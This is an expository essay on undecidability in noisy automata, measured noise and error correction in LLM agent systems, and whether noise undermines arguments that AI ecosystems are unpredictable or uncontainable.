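Therefore, no algorithm can take a noise rate from one of these windows and determine whether larger grids store a qubit for longer and longer. The circuits also have no error threshold. Infinitely many inputs make the machine halt and infinitely many do not, and the windows approach zero as n grows, so windows of both types lie below any positive noise rate. This does not contradict the threshold theorems, which show only that suitably designed circuits work at every sufficiently low rate.

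The windows are open intervals, so a small enough change in the noise rate does not affect the outcome. A Turing-complete logistic map, by contrast, needs an exact parameter value. Douglas and Mghirbi do not claim that their results also hold under small changes to the gates.

### How the circuit senses its noise rate

The circuit has to estimate the noise rate from the errors. It copies sampling bits along rows of different lengths, and noise can replace a bit at each copying step. A row at depth r has 2 × 4ʳ − 1 steps, which is 31 at depth 2 and 127 at depth 3. If noise replaces a bit with probability 0.001 per step, it affects about 3% of the bits in the shorter rows and 12% in the longer ones. The circuit can distinguish these depths by counting errors over many rows.

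If the noise is four times weaker, the same percentages occur one level deeper, in rows of 127 and 511 steps. The depth at which a certain share of bits has changed therefore roughly indicates the noise rate on a logarithmic scale. Every rate within window n gives the same depth, where the circuit simulates the machine on input n.

In the six-dimensional version, two dimensions contain a square chart that records the machine's run. The other four hold a quantum code at every point of the chart, and local operations repair the code. The user prepares the chart together with the qubit, and the circuit checks the chart piece by piece. If the chart contains a mistake, or a noise test gives the wrong depth, the circuit resets the stored qubits. The user therefore cannot save a qubit in a forgetting window by preparing a chart for a different input.

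The chart also contains a counter that eventually triggers a reset. If the machine runs forever, the chart's side can be a quarter of the grid's side L, and without errors the counter lasts at least 2^(L/4) − 1 rounds, ignoring fractions. If the machine halts, valid charts have a maximum size, so a larger grid does not make the counter last longer.

Douglas and Mghirbi proved that no encoding helps in a forgetting window by using the fact that quantum information cannot be copied. They showed that after enough rounds, each part of the grid is very unlikely to still affect the output. One could then, in theory, produce two outputs from one input, each with exactly the statistics of the real output. Repeating this j times gives 2ʲ equally good outputs. Because they cannot all be good copies of the qubit, each has a fidelity of at most 1/2 + 1/2^(j+1). With 32 outputs, this bound is about 0.516.

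### Storage times in different dimensions

The guaranteed storage time in the storing windows depends on the dimension. These bounds hold for sufficiently large grids of side L, where c stands for a positive constant that differs between circuits:

| Dimensions | Guaranteed storage time | Proven upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a ring) | cL | Exponential in L |
| 3 | cL | 201L plus a constant |
| 4 | exp(cL^α), with α below 0.0002 | Exponential in L⁴ |
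| 6 | 2^(cL) | Exponential in L⁴ |

The four-dimensional bound applies to noise that replaces all the qubits at a site together, and the one-dimensional bound to noise that acts on each qubit separately. Each of the other two circuits has a version for each type of noise. The four-dimensional time eventually grows faster than any power of L, but only at extremely large L, because L^α reaches 2 only when L is greater than 2⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰⁵.

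The ring's design is based on Gács's one-dimensional automaton. One hierarchy of simulated automata serves as a clock that schedules the quantum error correction, and another runs the machine on the selected input. The proof shows that the qubit is protected during one tick of the highest clock level that fits on the ring. That tick lasts a number of steps proportional to L, which explains the linear bound. Without the part that selects an input, the same design stores a qubit for a time proportional to L at every sufficiently low noise rate.

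### What the undecidability result does not cover

Given a method of encoding and decoding, a program can compute the circuit's exact fidelity for any finite size, time and rational noise rate. For the methods that Douglas and Mghirbi prescribe in one, three and six dimensions, some such calculation refutes the storage guarantee if the machine halts. If the machine runs forever, every calculation within the guaranteed range succeeds, but no finite number of successes can, in general, establish the guarantee.

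No real device is likely to resemble these circuits. Each site contains a fixed but very large number of qubits, and the operations connect sites over very long distances. In the six-dimensional version, the probability that noise resamples the sampling bits at a site in one round must be below about 10⁻⁵⁷⁸⁷⁹². Encoding and decoding must act on the whole grid without noise. The theorems also do not cover rates between the windows, so they do not show that undecidability is common among noisy memories.

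### Undecidability in automata that forget quickly

Some questions remain undecidable even for automata whose initial state quickly stops affecting their behavior. One such question, as Marcovici and Taati proved, is whether a noisy automaton has an invariant Bernoulli measure. In two or more dimensions, no algorithm can distinguish the automata for which the uniform Bernoulli measure is invariant from those with no invariant Bernoulli measure. This holds even if every symbol has a positive chance of appearing in every cell, and even if the algorithm may give any answer, or never answer, for automata in neither group.

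The proof uses Kari's theorem that no algorithm can determine whether a two-dimensional deterministic automaton is surjective. It starts with such an automaton whose rule can produce every symbol, and adds noise that, with probability κ, replaces each cell's symbol with a uniformly random one. If the automaton is surjective, the rule and the noise both preserve the uniform distribution, so that distribution is invariant under the noisy automaton.

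Conversely, suppose some Bernoulli measure is invariant. The cells are then independent after each complete step. The noise acts on each cell separately and never turns two different distributions into the same one, so the cells must already have been independent before the noise. Every symbol had positive probability then, and so did every finite pattern. The rule can therefore produce every finite pattern, so the automaton is surjective.

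The argument works for any rational κ between 0 and 1, so the noise can be very strong. For a rule that depends on nine cells, κ = 0.9 is enough to make the automaton converge from any initial state to its only invariant measure, which a program can then compute to any accuracy. But an approximation, however accurate, cannot always show whether the cells are exactly independent or very slightly correlated.

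In one dimension, a finite check is enough. If each cell depends on two neighbouring cells and there are k symbols, the check is whether a single step preserves the probabilities of all words of up to k + 1 symbols. With two symbols, there are 14 such words. Marcovici and Taati conjecture that finite checks also exist in every dimension if the cells update at random times instead of all together.

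## Noise and error correction in systems built from AI models

The theorems so far assume a known rule and a known type of noise. Systems built from AI models have several types of noise at once, and nobody can write down their rule in a useful form, so researchers have to measure how the noise affects information. Most of these systems use large language models, which are neural networks that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent is a model that can also use tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and reads the results before its next step.

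Suppose someone asks an agent to book a train to Leeds. Noise that changes only the wording of the agent's messages adds variation, but later steps can still use the destination. If the agent overwrites the only copy of the request with "London", the destination is lost. If the system keeps the original email, a second agent can check the booking against it and correct any error.

### Sampling, rounding and human input

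At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same text.

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports that Qwen3-235B produced 80 different texts when given the same request for information about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, and eight gave it as New York City.

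The answers differ because of rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. A server handles many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers. The rounding is deterministic, but each answer depends on how busy the server is, which looks random to the user. When Thinking Machines made the order independent of the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical. For a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, this change increased the time for 1,000 short answers from 26 to 42 seconds.

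Changes in the input have a larger effect. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when the same prompt was repeated at temperature 0, about 24% of gpt-4o-mini's outputs and 9% of Llama 3.1 8B's were distinct. Small changes to the prompts, like those between different users, raised these figures to 57% and 27%. At temperature 0.7, nearly every run gave a new text. The comparison is based on wording, so two answers with the same meaning can count as different. Sampling and rounding add variation without necessarily erasing anything. Human input also adds variation, but it can bring in new information or restore what the agents have lost, for example if the traveller mentions Leeds again.

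Small differences grow when an agent acts on its own text. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, recorded 60,000 attempts by coding agents to fix problems from a set of 500, using the models Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2. Attempts at the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then used different strategies. The share of problems solved was much steadier, with the best and worst of ten runs of the same agent differing by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Temperature 0 did not reduce this spread.

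An AI agent can get the same score on every run even when its actions differ in ways that matter. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) repeated clinical tasks five times with Qwen and Llama models. In 38 groups of repeated runs, the agents placed different medical orders but always got the same pass-or-fail verdict. In 36 of these groups, all five runs failed.

### Silent hardware errors

A faulty chip can produce a wrong result without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's training runs on 16,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculations, had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, and that about 1.4% of these failures were silent corruption in a GPU. That is roughly one silent corruption every eight days. Google reports one every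 one to two weeks in its own clusters.

Many bit errors in a model's calculations have no effect on its answers. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes an experiment that flipped single bits in the calculations of OpenBioLLM, a medical model with 8 billion parameters. Flips in the lowest 24 bits of a 32-bit sum had no effect. Flips in the highest eight bits changed the text in 73 of 86 trials but changed the chosen answer in only five.

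Errors during training can last longer because they may alter the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), faulty machines reached about the same training loss (a measure of prediction error) as healthy ones, but their weights drifted towards a different solution. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao found that some faults act like harmless noise, while others cause sudden jumps in the loss or permanent changes to the weights. In their tests on LLaMA models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters, repeating the latest training step after an alarm largely prevented the damage. The correct weights are lost if there is neither an alarm nor an earlier saved copy.

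Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let it repair small errors, but it works less well when many bits fail together. According to *RangeGuard* (2026), uncorrectable memory errors interrupted Meta's 54-day Llama 3 405B training run 72 times, about once every 18 hours. Errors in calculations also tend to affect several bits. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU and found that single-bit flips were a minority of the resulting errors and that the errors were not independent.

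Error-correcting memory cannot catch a wrong calculation, because it stores the wrong result unchanged. Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance and report that standard tests miss more than 60% of such devices. Their system repeats the suspicious calculation on two groups of chips and looks for the first difference. All other randomness must be removed from the calculation, or healthy chips would also give different results. By July 2026 the system had handled 40 incidents.

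### Why text resists small errors

Choosing a token removes most numerical errors. If the two most probable tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, an error of 0.001 does not change which one is chosen at temperature 0. An error that small matters only when two tokens are almost tied, as they presumably were when the model named Feynman's birthplace. The machines that round to the nearest whole number at every step withstand errors in a similar way.

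A numerical error that changes a token becomes part of the text, which the model rereads at every later step. Text therefore filters out small errors but preserves large ones, along with everything else written in it. The noisy analog networks discussed earlier gradually lose even a single bit because noise blurs their whole state at every step, which does not happen to a word in an agent's notes.

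Agents can also keep information in files and databases, where it survives after they stop working. The hardware stores it very reliably. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a 2007 CERN study that wrote about 97 petabytes and found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted, or roughly one byte in a billion. A bigger risk is probably that an agent overwrites a file, leaves something out of a summary or passes on a wrong message. Few measurements of how often this happens seem to exist. Rereading a file reproduces any mistakes in it, so correcting them requires a second copy or some independent check.

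### Tests and retries

A test provides such a check. If a program fails its tests, an agent can discard the attempt and start again from the original request. This erases information, as all error correction must, but the agent keeps the request, which is the information that matters.

In one of its two setups in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on the first attempt. In five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once, but only 15.5% every time. If every attempt at every problem independently had a 34.4% chance of success, these figures would be about 88% and 0.5%. The model solves some problems almost always and others almost never, and retries help mainly with those in between. *AgentLens* (2026) found a similar mixture when it ran GLM-5.1 five times on 32 test points for coding agents. The model always passed 15, always failed one, and had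 mixed results on 16.

The 52.9% figure also depends on having a way to recognise the successful attempt, which the benchmark's tests provide here. Without a reliable test, an agent has five different answers and no way to tell which is right.

### A million steps without an error

When no test is available, agents can vote. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to complete the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes 1,048,575 moves.

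Each call to gpt-4.1-mini handled one move. The prompt contained a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current positions of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the resulting positions. A program collected replies until one answer had appeared three more times than any other, then put the winning positions into the next prompt. It discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. About 0.1% of short replies were wrong, compared with about 10% of those longer than 700 tokens.

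If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it is the first to gain a lead of k votes with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Suppose each reply is wrong with probability 0.001 and the errors are independent. Without voting, the chance of completing the puzzle without error would be about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. If the winning reply must lead by two votes, the chance is about 35%, and with a lead of three it is about 99.9%. For a puzzle a thousand times longer, a lead of one more vote would keep the chance about the same. The required lead grows logarithmically with the puzzle's length, as redundancy does in von Neumann's networks, but here the program that counts the votes is practically free of errors.

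The full run needed at least three replies per move, or more than three million calls to the model. In general, the cost of running the model grows in proportion to s log s for s steps. Splitting the task into single moves is essential because two replies agree only if every move in them matches. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves, the expected cost would be more than 10,000 times higher under the same assumptions.

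The errors were not completely independent. In a trial that ran the same 10,000 moves twice, no move went wrong both times, but each run had only about ten errors, so this rules out only a strong correlation. In the full run, one move took 18 rounds of voting, and the first two replies for a move were both wrong more often than chance would predict, especially when the program accepted long or badly formatted replies.

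Voting kept the disk positions correct over a million steps, even though individual replies were wrong much more often than once in a million. But the puzzle suits this method unusually well, because the model received the strategy, every move had one correct answer, and the positions contained everything the next call needed. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important tasks can be split up like this.

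### When models make the same mistakes

Voting also requires that wrong answers rarely win a majority. Suppose a model is wrong 17% of the time on average. In one case, it has the same 17% chance of error on every question. In the other, a tenth of the questions are misleading and it gets them wrong 80% of the time, but it errs on only 10% of the rest. Even if all the votes on a given question are independent, the results are very different:

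| Number of votes | Majority wrong if all questions are equally hard | Majority wrong if a tenth are misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 7.7% | 11.5% |
| 11 | 0.5% | 9.9% |
| Very many | 0% | 10% |

With many votes, the majority is right on all the ordinary questions and wrong on all the misleading ones. More votes from the same model cannot correct this, so one might ask different models instead.

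But different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average in data from Hugging Face, compared with 13% for random choices. In data from HELM, another collection of test results, the figure was 60%. The errors of more accurate models were more strongly correlated, so using better models may make the remaining errors harder to correct by majority vote.

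An older comparison, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions that all 37 tested models got wrong, out of about 12,000 in the MMLU-Pro test. If each model had independently missed half of the questions, the expected number would be close to zero. Some of these questions may be very hard or have a faulty answer key. The wording can also make one wrong answer attractive to every model. To allow for this, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates from other models how much agreement to expect on each question. However, shared errors affect a vote in the same way whether they come from the models or from the question.

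When most of the models make the same mistake, voting will not recover the correct information and may replace a correct minority answer with a wrong one. The correct information may still be in a file, and a test that does not rely on a model's judgement can still catch the error.

### Success on longer tasks

Most agents don't vote on every step, and they fail more often on longer tasks. The research organisation METR measures this with the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans take to do tasks that an agent completes with 50% probability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter.

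Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why AI agents succeed less often on longer tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, its success rate halves each time the task lengthens by the agent's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), as in radioactive decay. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon.

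Hamilton (2026) fitted a more general curve, in which the success rate on a task of length t is

exp(−(t/s)ᵏ).

Here s sets the time scale, and k = 1 gives Ord's constant failure rate. Estimates of k were below 1 for every model, and many were around 0.6. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. With k = 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would complete about 6% of 100-hour tasks, compared with 0.1% under the constant rate. But it would reach 99% success only on tasks of about half a minute, compared with almost nine minutes under the constant rate.

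Such curves can also arise because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose agents pass each hour of an easy task with probability 0.9 and each hour of a hard task with probability 0.3. If half the tasks of every length are easy, the average success rate is 60% for one-hour tasks, 45% for two-hour tasks and 38% for three-hour tasks. The failure rate per hour seems to fall from 40% to 25% and then 16%, although it never changes within any task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that curves like METR's are compatible with both explanations, and even with a failure rate that rises during each task.

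In METR's data, all of a model's runs on the same task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent, as Nguyen and Fithian noted earlier in 2026. Zhao used repeated runs to estimate how the failure rate changes within a task. For five frontier models in METR's first data release, the estimates are evidence against a constant or falling rate, but they depend on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data. With the second release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human working times. Zhao concludes that settling the question would require experiments that vary the length of the same task.

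A falling success rate shows that agents don't correct all their errors, but not that they lose information about their earlier states. In the office software tasks of *SaaS-Bench* (2026), small early differences between runs led to very different final results, particularly in tasks that involved several applications. The final state of such a system still contains information about an early random choice. Noise that erased this information would make runs that started differently become indistinguishable.

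### Conversations that settle down

The best evidence for forgetting comes from long conversations between models. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model converse for 1,000 rounds without a set topic. They ran three such conversations with each of GPT-5.6-Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4. To compare meanings, they used another model to turn texts into lists of numbers, which are close together if the texts have similar meanings.

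The vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning soon stopped changing. The average distance between the last 500 rounds and the first ten was 0.19, where 0 means no difference. In a separate comparison, human discussions on Reddit matched for topic and length covered a wider range of meanings.

Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of changes, including random disturbances every 30 rounds, and none reliably produced a wider range of coherent content. When they raised the temperature from 0 to 2, Phi-4 used about 36 times as many different words, but the measured distance between its text and the start of the conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02. At such a high temperature, the text may be so disordered that the measuring model does not distinguish between passages. More randomness in word choice therefore does not necessarily make the meaning more varied.

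These conversations became narrower, but this does not show that they lost information about how they began. The late rounds stayed close to the early ones, and a classifier could still recognise which model had written the text after many rounds. All runs began with the same prompt, so the experiment could not test whether different starts lead to the same end.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) varied how the conversations started. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation moved towards a style typical of that model, and runs with different random seeds ended in similar states. In mixed pairs, some models influenced their partners more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a strong influence, while GPT-4.1 nano adapted easily. Ko and Geiping subtracted the average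 for each topic before comparing the texts, so their results show a common style across topics, not that the conversations lost their topics.

A stronger example is the "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic described in 2025. Ko and Geiping recount that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with very little vocabulary. Text like this probably retains little information about how the conversation began. But the earlier messages are still available if the models can reread them or a program has saved them. To measure forgetting directly, one could start many conversations with different facts and test whether the models can still use those facts after hundreds of rounds.

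## Does noise defeat the irreducibility argument about AI ecosystems?

An AI ecosystem is a large population of AI agents that trade, compete and work together, along with the tools they use and the people who give them tasks. Some researchers argue that nobody can predict what such an ecosystem will do, so the only way to find out is to let it run. They reason that interacting AI systems can carry out any computation, and that the future of a system that can do this is undecidable or computationally irreducible.

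### Who argues this way

*Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (Wolfram, 2023) comes closest to the full argument. Wolfram expects a "civilization of AIs" that people will understand no better than they understand the weather. He writes that one can set AIs on a path, but then "you just have to wait and see". He also thinks nobody could prove that an AI will never do anything "crazy", under any realistic definition of the word. In *Games between Programs* (2026), Wolfram studied small programs that play repeated games against each other and concluded that "there's basically no choice but to run them and see what happens". He mentions competition between AIs as one application.

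In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram argues that a forecaster, whether human or AI, is also a computing system. Its computations are at most as sophisticated as those of the system it is forecasting, so it cannot systematically predict what the system will do faster than the system does it. This argument relies on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, an unproven hypothesis that almost all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple are equally powerful computers.

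Other researchers start from theorems. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that "total containment is, in principle, impossible" for a machine far more intelligent than people. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) infers from universality that no hierarchy of controls can make advanced AI fully predictable. It recommends an ecosystem of competing AIs instead, so that no single one dominates. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without theorems, arguing that nobody can anticipate every situation an agent will meet. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) proposes that students apply Rice's theorem to claims that an AI is "aligned", since such guarantees "can never be total".

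Alfonseca and colleagues ask whether one can check a program for safety, which is not the same as forecasting a population. The full argument about ecosystems combines steps with very different support:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Agents that write and run code can carry out any computation, given enough storage | Follows from how computers work |
| The behaviour of the whole population is universal too | Assumption |
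| No algorithm answers every long-run question about universal systems | Theorems of Turing and Rice |
| The questions people ask about the population have no shortcut | Wolfram's hypothesis |
| Only running the population shows what it will do | Inference from the other steps |

### Universal parts and the behaviour of the whole

Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, distinguish between computers that people build and systems that people only interpret as computers, such as ant colonies and economies. The engineers who build a computer decide in advance which physical states stand for which data. With an ant colony, the observer has to choose this decoding, and the same colony can be interpreted as performing many different computations depending on the choice.

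An AI ecosystem seems to belong to both groups. Its chips have a fixed decoding and can run any program that fits in memory, but nobody has specified how the prices, alliances and fashions among the agents would encode a computation. Running on universal chips does not show that the ecosystem is hard to predict, because a million pocket-calculator apps also run on universal computers and are easy to predict.

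Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, and that the state of the world can supply it with any input. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge objected in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people usually have reasons for what they do. Today's coding agents run programs they have just written, so they largely satisfy the assumption about ability. But they write those programs for particular tasks, which makes some outcomes much more likely than others.

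### What the safety theorems rule out

The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues adapts Turing's. Suppose a checker could determine, for every program and input, whether running the program harms people. For any Turing machine, we can write a program that first simulates the machine and then does something harmful. This program causes harm exactly when the machine halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

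CSER replies that this rules out a checker that works for all programs, but not a proof about a particular program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to check, and engineers have verified much larger programs. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves accept that checks with a small error rate may be possible.

We can also allow a checker to answer "unknown". An operator who runs only programs that have been proven safe would reject the program in the proof above without finding out whether its machine halts. This rule would also keep some harmless and useful programs from running.

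*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. A fixed rule turns each program into its next version. For certain rules, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the rewrite changes the program's safety status. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which applies because keeping the same safety status after the rewrite is itself a property of what a program does.

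The paper then concludes that even when the present version is known to be safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be, unless the system has stopped changing. This does not follow, and the paper's own example contradicts it. In that example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the rewrite produces a version that can answer only the input 0. The next version is never safe, so an algorithm that always outputs "no" is correct.

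Other rewrite rules do make the question undecidable. One such rule makes the new version get stuck on input n if the old version returns 1 on any input up to n. Suppose the old version returns 1 on input n if a given Turing machine halts at step n, and 0 otherwise. The old version returns an output on every input, but the new version does so only if the Turing machine runs forever.

A system can also keep changing and remain provably safe in the same sense. If each version answers every input with a number one higher than the previous version gave, the system never stops changing, but a short proof by induction shows that every version answers every input.

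### Does an ecosystem meet the conditions of the noise theorems?

Theorems by Braverman and colleagues show that random noise makes the long-run statistics of many systems computable. The theorems are not about AI, and using them against the irreducibility argument assumes that an AI ecosystem is fixed and bounded, that its noise erases information, and that it reaches a steady state soon enough to matter.

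Self-modification alone does not violate the condition that the system be fixed. If we count the agents' code, prompts and weights as part of the state, the rule is how the chips process them, and it stays the same when an agent rewrites its code. Growth is a bigger problem, because an ecosystem that gains a data centre has more possible states. We could include in the state all the memory the ecosystem might ever have, provided there is a known maximum.

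Braverman and colleagues also assume that the system is closed, but an AI ecosystem receives instructions, news and newly designed chips from outside. To treat it as closed, we would have to include people and much of the rest of the world, and the theorems would then no longer be of practical help.

The noise must also erase information faster than the system can restore it. The measurements in the previous section suggest that much of the randomness in AI systems changes the wording or the order of actions but leaves files intact. Tests, backups and votes repair some of the damage. Suppose five agents each keep a copy of a fact, each copy has a 1% chance of being lost each day, and the surviving copies replace the lost ones overnight. If the losses are independent, all five copies disappear on the same day about once every 27 million years. If a shared fault also has a 1 in 100,000 chance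 each day of destroying all the copies, the fact lasts about 270 years on average. Both times are far longer than most forecasts need to cover.

Conversations without a permanent record may well lose information about their past much faster, so an ecosystem can meet the condition in some parts and violate it in others.

Even a finite system with perfect backups eventually loses information about its initial state if every part can fail. But its steady state may be irrelevant to the period of interest. If nobody replaced a data centre's chips, for example, they would all be broken in the steady state. If people do replace them, and also introduce new AI models every few months, the ecosystem may never come close to a steady state. A forecast for next year would then have to start from the present state, as for any system in a long transient.

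Noise therefore does not defeat the argument, but it weakens the claim that running a system is the way to predict it. Suppose that, from the same start, a population ends in outcome A 60% of the time and in outcome B 40% of the time. A single trial run then matches the real outcome only 52% of the time, while always predicting A is right 60% of the time. Simulation has to estimate the probabilities, which takes many runs, and any method that gives the same probabilities with less computation is just as good.

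### Finite memory and 2^N states

Every real AI ecosystem has finite memory. If its rule is fixed and it receives no outside input, every yes-or-no question about its long-run behaviour is therefore decidable. Gumbau Mezquita attributes a similar reply to Melo and colleagues, who proposed in 2025 restricting AI to finite systems that are guaranteed to halt.

The paper's answer uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A program can check a logical statement in any one finite structure by exhaustive search, but no algorithm can determine, for every such statement, whether it holds in all finite structures. The proof encodes a Turing machine's run as a finite grid of times and tape cells, so that a suitable grid exists if and only if the machine halts. The problem is undecidable because it sets no limit on the size of the structures, as with noisy automata on unlimited grids.

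Undecidability matters for an ecosystem whose growth has no known limit. If an operator sets a maximum size, the guarantee only has to hold up to that size, which makes the problem decidable again. The remaining difficulty is the amount of computation needed to decide it.

A system with N reliable bits has 2^N possible states. Suppose an ecosystem has N = 10¹⁸, or 125 petabytes. The number of states is then

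2^(10¹⁸) ≈ 10^(3 × 10¹⁷).

This number has about 3 × 10¹⁷ digits. Printing it at one digit per second would take about 9.5 billion years. The finite-memory argument guarantees only that the system halts or repeats a state within a number of steps this large, so it offers no practical reassurance. Noise hardly helps, because even if it made 99% of the bits useless, the number of states would still have about 3 × 10¹⁵ digits.

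However, a system with an enormous number of states can still be easy to predict. An unedited 125-petabyte archive has just as many possible states, and it will almost certainly contain the same files next year. The calculation therefore removes one reason to expect easy prediction, but it isn't evidence of irreducibility.

Most practical questions are also about what happens by a certain date, so a long enough simulation can answer them. But a forecast has to be ready before the ecosystem reaches that date. Without a shortcut, a forecaster who wants to know within a month what the ecosystem will do over the next year needs a simulator about 12 times as fast as the ecosystem. If the ecosystem already uses a large share of the world's AI chips, nobody has one that fast. This is an inference from irreducibility, and it would hold even if every question about the ecosystem were decidable.

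### Systems that nobody chose at random

Another reply is that universality is rare. Rojas and Yampolsky proved that a logistic map with a randomly chosen parameter is Turing-complete with probability zero. They chose a parameterized family of maps partly because a "typical" computer program is hard to define.

The theorem has little bearing on AI, because nobody picks AI systems at random. Engineers design chips to run any program, and developers train agents to write programs. Engineers also design chips to keep this ability despite small changes in voltage, whereas a tiny change in a logistic map's parameter can destroy its universality.

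Developers can also favour predictability by keeping only the agents that pass their tests. But passing a test shows little about cases outside it. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, Wolfram examined about 4 billion small Turing machines and found more than 9 million that add 1 to a number. Another machine gives the right answer for every number up to 62 but turns 63 into 72, so a developer who tested it only on the first 60 numbers would have accepted it.

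### Hard details and easy totals

The weakest step in the irreducibility argument is from a system's detailed behaviour to the questions people ask about it. One of Wolfram's own examples combines complicated behaviour with a predictable result. It is a cellular automaton that is supposed to turn a block of n cells into a block of 2n. Its interior looks random, and the time it takes to settle fluctuates with no obvious pattern. Yet Wolfram argued from the behaviour of its outer layer that the pattern can never spread too far and always settles at the right width. One can therefore know the final width without running the automaton, even if there is no shortcut for the settling time.

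The small programs in *Games between Programs* are not strong evidence for irreducibility either. When two machines with three states each play against each other, their moves start repeating after at most eight steps, in a cycle of at most nine steps, so the first seventeen steps are enough to determine every later move. Wolfram also ran games with more complicated programs, but his evidence for irreducibility there is that he and others have not found a shortcut, and such experiments cannot prove that none exists.

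In another experiment, he let two machines evolve by random mutations, keeping each mutation that did not lower the mutated machine's score. The machines soon lost all visible trace of their original design. If agent populations behave this way, their distant future may depend little on how they began, although nobody could predict which agents would appear along the way.

Wolfram accepts that people will mostly observe totals and averages of what AIs do, and that irreducible systems always contain "pockets" of predictable behaviour. He expects AIs to follow large-scale laws that may resemble those of physics or psychology, but also to produce surprises comparable to a hurricane. His claim is much weaker than the claim that nobody can predict anything without waiting to see what happens.

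Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues themselves rely on a prediction of this kind. They argue that if agents' goals are independent, the probability of all of them turning harmful at once falls exponentially with their number. For ten agents with a 10% chance each, that probability would be one in ten billion. But different models often make the same mistakes, so the real risk could be much higher.

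Whether the details average out depends on how strongly the agents influence each other. Suppose a million agents each choose between two suppliers, and each choice depends on a long computation that nobody can shorten. If the choices behave like independent coin tosses, the first supplier's share will almost certainly be between 49.8% and 50.2%. If all the agents copy one leader, the share will be 0% or 100%, and predicting which is as hard as predicting the result of the leader's computation. Universality is the same in both cases, so we cannot use it to determine which one applies.

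### Measuring how long a population remembers

Experiments could show which parts of an agent population stop being affected by their past. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which groups of language models debated subjects such as euthanasia while provocateurs tried to change their opinions. In groups of proprietary models, the provocateur was a person. The tone of the debate, scored from −1 to 1, dipped after the provocations and then rose to nearly 1. Groups of open models included two hostile models, and scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for longer before recovering to at least 0.9.

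Agents can become polite again and still remember what someone said, so a recovery in tone does not show that the information is gone. Braverman and colleagues define memory as the information that one state carries about a later one, and this definition suggests a more direct test.

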